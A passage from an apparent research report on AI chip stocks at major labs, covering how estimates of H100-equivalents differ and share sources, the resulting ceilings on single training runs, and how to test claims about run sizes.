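| Dies or packages | Nvidia's 3.6 million Blackwells and everyone else's 1.8 million | 2.0 |
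| Fleet or one year's purchases | Meta's 350,000 H100s and the 200,000 it still needed in 2024 | 1.8 |
| Planned or running | Two estimates of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 | 1.7 |
| Unit of measure | Google's TPUs by power and by 8-bit speed | 1.7 |
| Part of a year or all of it | The four clouds' Hoppers, by Nvidia's count and by Omdia's | 1.3 |
| Different chips | Hopper sales in early 2024, with and without H20s | 1.3 |
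| Price | Two average prices for Hopper, $31,500 and $25,000 | 1.3 |

AI 2027 estimated that Anthropic had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 209,000. AI 2027 attributed much of its figure to a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received only about 300,000 Trainium2s in all of 2024, which means much of that cluster can't have been running yet. Epoch AI calculated its figure from Anthropic's spending.

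Most of the larger gaps between estimates disappear once a reader checks what each number counts. Uncertainty about price remains because nobody outside Nvidia knows the true average for most chips. The shares of individual buyers are also uncertain. Even after differences over H20s and timing are resolved, Microsoft's Hopper purchases in 2024 could have been anywhere from about 500,000 to 650,000.

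Growth rates also depend on the dates chosen. According to Epoch AI's table page, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both can be right, because the first period includes the 2023 surge in sales that followed ChatGPT's release.

### Why agreement between estimates is weak evidence

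The *Financial Times*, Confino, heise online and Data Center Dynamics all reported Omdia's figures for 2024, so their four articles count as one estimate. Similarly, Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025) and SiliconANGLE both took the $40 billion figure from the *Financial Times*, so their agreement does not confirm it.

Researchers' models share sources too. AI 2027 estimated how many H100e each company added in 2024 partly from Omdia's figures on spending. Epoch AI's 2026 inputs, which also draw on Omdia, give nearly the same results for three of the four companies:

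| Company | AI 2027 | With Epoch AI's 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 million | about 990,000 |
| Microsoft | 800,000 | about 820,000 |
| Amazon | 700,000 | 460,000–650,000 |
| Meta | 550,000 | about 580,000 |

The two estimates differ for Amazon because they treat its own chips differently. The upper end of the range for Amazon assumes that it added a million of its older Trainium and Inferentia chips, and the lower end assumes that it added none. The estimates match for the other three companies, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the two models had separate sources. If Omdia misjudged Microsoft's purchases, for example, both estimates would probably be wrong in the same direction.

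Some checks are also partly circular. Epoch AI tests Omdia's shares by checking whether they fit each company's capital spending, but Omdia used capital spending to make its estimates, so a match is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that it relies heavily on the research that analysts make public, and warns against treating it as a substitute for the rest of their research.

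Omdia can also be badly wrong. It estimated that Meta deployed about 1.5 million of its own MTIA chips in 2024. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands", far fewer than Omdia's estimate despite having another year to add more. For Google, Omdia counted about 1.5 million TPUs in 2024, while Epoch AI's table has 2.2 million. A delay between delivery and deployment would explain less than a third of that gap.

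Figures from the companies that make or buy the chips are the best test of the estimates, and have often contradicted them. Amazon's count of its Trainium2s was far below Epoch AI's, Huang's count of Blackwells was above Epoch AI's, and Nvidia's count of the clouds' Hoppers was above both Omdia's and Epoch AI's. Before Nvidia showed its slide, Omdia and Bloomberg agreed closely on Microsoft's share, even though Omdia's count for the four clouds may have been a quarter too low.

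## How large a training run could these stocks support?

If every chip OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had worked on a single model for 90 days, the training run could have used at most about 4.7 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The largest run whose hardware has been made public, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, probably used about a seventh as many.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations the chips perform, and they estimate it from the hardware with one formula:

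training compute = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

For OpenAI, the first number is its 1.74 million H100e. The H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit, half its 8-bit speed. At 35% of peak, a 90-day run comes to

1,740,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷

Every million H100e therefore supports about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The same calculation gives 4.3 × 10²⁷ for Google DeepMind, 3.2 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic, 2.7 × 10²⁷ for Meta's lab and 1.7 × 10²⁷ for SpaceXAI.

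The 35% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical figure for large training runs at 30–50%. An early guide to the method by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for language models, and AI 2027 assumes 40%. OpenAI's ceiling would be 4.0 × 10²⁷ at 30% and 6.7 × 10²⁷ at 50%. The fraction seems to be changing slowly, since Epoch AI found that it rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models with usable data.

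The 90-day figure is based on past runs. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, took 90 to 165 days.

### How much of the fleet can one run get?

A lab also needs compute to serve its users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). If all the R&D compute had gone to one run, the ceiling would be 2.3 × 10²⁷.

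Most R&D compute doesn't go to the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates, from figures OpenAI had shown investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

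Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this was true only of OpenAI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The final runs' share of operations was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because failed jobs and waiting time make experiments use chips less efficiently.

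If OpenAI had kept its end-2025 stock for a full year, the half used for R&D would have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If final training runs took 9.6% of those operations, they would total about 9 × 10²⁶ for the year. At MiniMax's 22.6%, they would total about 2.1 × 10²⁷.

A training run's share of a company's computing over a year can understate the share of chips it uses while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 ran on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the start of that year and about 386,000 at the end, so it had roughly 200,000 in the middle if the stock grew at a steady percentage rate. The run would then have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's stock at the time. The same fractions of the end-2025 stock would support 0.9 to 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

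### The limit of a single site

The chips in a large training run must exchange results after every step, and a slow connection makes them all wait, so developers have usually trained their largest models at one site. Epoch AI describes training across several linked campuses as uncommon, though developers have demonstrated it at a smaller scale than the largest runs.

OpenAI's chips were spread over many sites. According to Epoch AI's timeline, at the end of 2025 it had access to about 370,000 H100e at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, 250,000 at Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, 210,000 at Microsoft's Goodyear site in Arizona and 150,000 at another Microsoft site. Microsoft also used some of these chips. Fairwater Atlanta alone could have supported about 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Linking all four sites would have raised that to 2.6 × 10²⁷, a little over half of the ceiling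 for the whole fleet.

The timeline shows Abilene growing from 250,000 H100e in late March 2026 to 510,000 on 23 May, so the March date given for the site's 590-megawatt estimate looks about two months too early. With 510,000 H100e, the formula gives 1.4 × 10²⁷.

Epoch AI's database of data centres now has these five sites at the top. The last column assumes that the whole site works on one model for 90 days:

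| Site | Users | H100e | 90-day ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Memphis) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Anthropic | 818,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Prometheus (Ohio) | Meta | 770,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

Several labs share Colossus 2, so none of them could use the full 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Anthropic's estimated 100,000 H100e and Google's 280,000 are both there, SpaceXAI has about 1.1 million left, enough for a training run of 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

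These figures go out of date within weeks. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power and New Carlisle ranked first with 1,037. The newer database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. Forecasts are even less reliable. Epoch AI's timeline projected that Prometheus would reach a million H100e by October 2026, about 30% more than it has now. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for the record-holding sites are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time.

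The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects a jump in size. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, which would raise the single-site ceiling to about 1.0 × 10²⁸.

### What have labs actually trained?

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. The electricity estimate provides a check on the operation count. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 Hoppers, and if they drew 70% of their rated power, 310 gigawatt-hours would have kept them running for about two months. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, they would have had to average 47%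 of their peak speed, which is high but within the usual range.

GPT-6 Astra was probably larger. Huang put its training hardware at "~100K+" Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, 100,000 GPUs equal 253,000 H100e, which would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% of peak. A 165-day run would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷.

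The training location is also consistent with Huang's count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that the company was training a model at the first Abilene site, according to *GPT 6*, an online log of news about OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene then had about 250,000 H100e, equivalent to almost exactly 100,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI works mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements about the site, so the estimate is a fairly independent check on Huang's count.

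| Model | Estimated operations | Share of OpenAI's 4.7 × 10²⁷ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3% | Comparison with earlier models |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | 2–10% | Estimated cluster size and duration |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 14% | Number of GPUs, assumed 90 days |

The share column only gives a sense of scale, since Anthropic and xAI trained two of these models on their own chips. The estimates also vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true number was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

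Outsiders have no comparable estimates for most of the newest models, so there may have been larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing that trend from Grok 4 would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e by then, just enough for a run of that size. Either a lab has done such a run without disclosing its hardware, or the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend.

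### Why are the runs so much smaller than the ceilings?

Labs want to know that a training recipe works before they commit months of chip time to it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a lab first needs experiments that show it has the right algorithm. The article also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements. If so, a lab can gain more by using compute to find such improvements than by making its next run as large as possible.

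OpenAI seems to have made that choice in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models with less compute through additional training after the main run, but it had not yet worked out how to scale that up and was under pressure to release a model. An estimator who assumed that bigger stocks mean bigger runs would have wrongly predicted an increase.

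Much of that additional training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving users, and it leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume that the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100, reaches 15–35% of peak in ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is.

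Reinforcement learning therefore takes up a larger share of a run's chip time than of its operations. Suppose a lab splits a 90-day run equally between ordinary training at 35% of peak and reinforcement learning at 10%. The average falls to 22.5%, and the ceiling for OpenAI's whole fleet falls from 4.7 × 10²⁷ to 3.0 × 10²⁷ operations. Reinforcement learning uses half the chip time but accounts for only 22% of the operations.

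It also weakens the single-site limit, because chips that generate attempts can work separately and send their results to the chips that update the model at another site. A lab could use most of a scattered fleet for this part of training, though the chips would run at a low fraction of their peak performance.

Labs may not use their future stocks mainly for training runs either. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading lab would use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic data and 35% for research experiments. Twenty percent of OpenAI's end-2025 stock would support about 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations every 90 days.

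### When could the ceiling be too low?

The 4.7 × 10²⁷ is only a ceiling for the assumptions behind it, and a lab could beat some of them. The table shows how much each change would raise it:

| Change | Multiplier | Ceiling for OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Train in 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 2.0 | 9.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Reach 50% of peak instead of 35% | 1.4 | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Train for 9 months instead of 90 days | 3.0 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
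| Start from the top of the interval for OpenAI's stock, 2.19 million H100e | 1.3 | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| All four | 10.8 | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |

Training in 8-bit is the most realistic of these, because the major labs already do much of it. The doubling is an upper limit, since chips that were waiting for data in 16-bit may wait for a larger part of the time in 8-bit. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so an 8-bit run can appear twice as large as a 16-bit run that used the same chips for the same time.

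A nine-month run is possible but probably a poor choice. Epoch AI reasons that a lab that starts a long run gives up the better chips and algorithms it could have used by starting later. It estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, which together make a dollar of compute about four times as useful after a year. If a lab fixes its methods at the start of a run of *T* years that must end on a given date, the useful compute is proportional to

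*T* × 4.05⁻ᵀ

This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A lab that can add new chips or switch methods partway through a run has less reason to stop. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027.

Moving chips from serving users to training could raise the 2.3 × 10²⁷ estimate, which counts only the R&D half, but not the 4.7 × 10²⁷ estimate, which already assumes that OpenAI serves nobody. Labs do move compute between products. According to *GPT 6*, Altman said in April 2026 that although he liked the video generator Sora, OpenAI had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies". Serving fewer users reduces revenue, but a lab might accept that for a few weeks to finish an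 important run.

A bigger problem for year-end estimates is that companies can rent more chips at short notice. The capacity that Anthropic rented from SpaceX was due to build up within two months, according to the stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Colossus 1 alone added about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4's entire training run used. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the capacity could also disappear within a single training run.

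Anthropic's stock of chips has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Subtracting the $15 billion a year for SpaceX leaves $25 billion, which would rent 1.7 to 2.5 million H100e at $1.15 to $1.70 per H100e-hour. With the SpaceX chips, Anthropic would have 2.0 to 2.9 million H100e, enough for a training run of at most 5.3 to 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate is too high if part of the money went to buying chips or buildings instead of renting. The evidence suggests 4 to 7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2026, which would support a run of 1.1 to 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

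### Ruling out a claimed run

To test a claim about a training run, an estimator can turn the formula around and calculate how many chips the run would have needed:

H100e needed = operations ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × fraction of peak × seconds)

A run of 10²⁸ operations in 90 days at 35% of peak needs 3.7 million H100e. That is more than twice the estimate of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 and well above the top of the estimate's interval, so OpenAI could not have done such a run at that time under ordinary conditions. With 8-bit training at 50% of peak, however, the same run needs only 1.3 million H100e. A careful estimator therefore rejects a claim outright only if it fails under the most generous assumptions, which for OpenAI at the end of 2025 means claims above about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. A run between 4.7 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ operations would have required unusual conditions, and anyone claiming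 one should be able to explain what they were.

Knowing where a model was trained makes the test much stricter, but a claim about a run's size is still hard to check without the run's length. In the filing Willison quotes, SpaceX wrote that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, which had about 560,000 H100e in April 2026 and 1.1 million by July. A 90-day run of 10²⁸ operations ending that July would have needed 1.3 million H100e from the first day, even with 8-bit training at 50% of peak, so the site was too small for it. Over six months, the same number of operations would have needed about 650,000 H100e on average, which the site's size doesn't rule out.

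The method can also catch reporting errors. PC Gamer's headline correctly gives the number of GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra as 100,000, but the article's text mistakenly puts the training on more than 100,000 "NVLink72" server racks. At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million Blackwells, or about 18 million H100e. That is ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and more than all the AI chips then running in the world. The racks would also need about 15 gigawatts of IT power, compared with OpenAI's 1.9.

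A claim can pass this test and still be false. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra took 2 × 10²⁷ operations to train, its stock of chips would have been large enough for the run. An outsider would have had reason to doubt the figure only because of Huang's and Brockman's remarks about the number of GPUs, since 100,000 Blackwells would have needed about nine months at 35% of peak.
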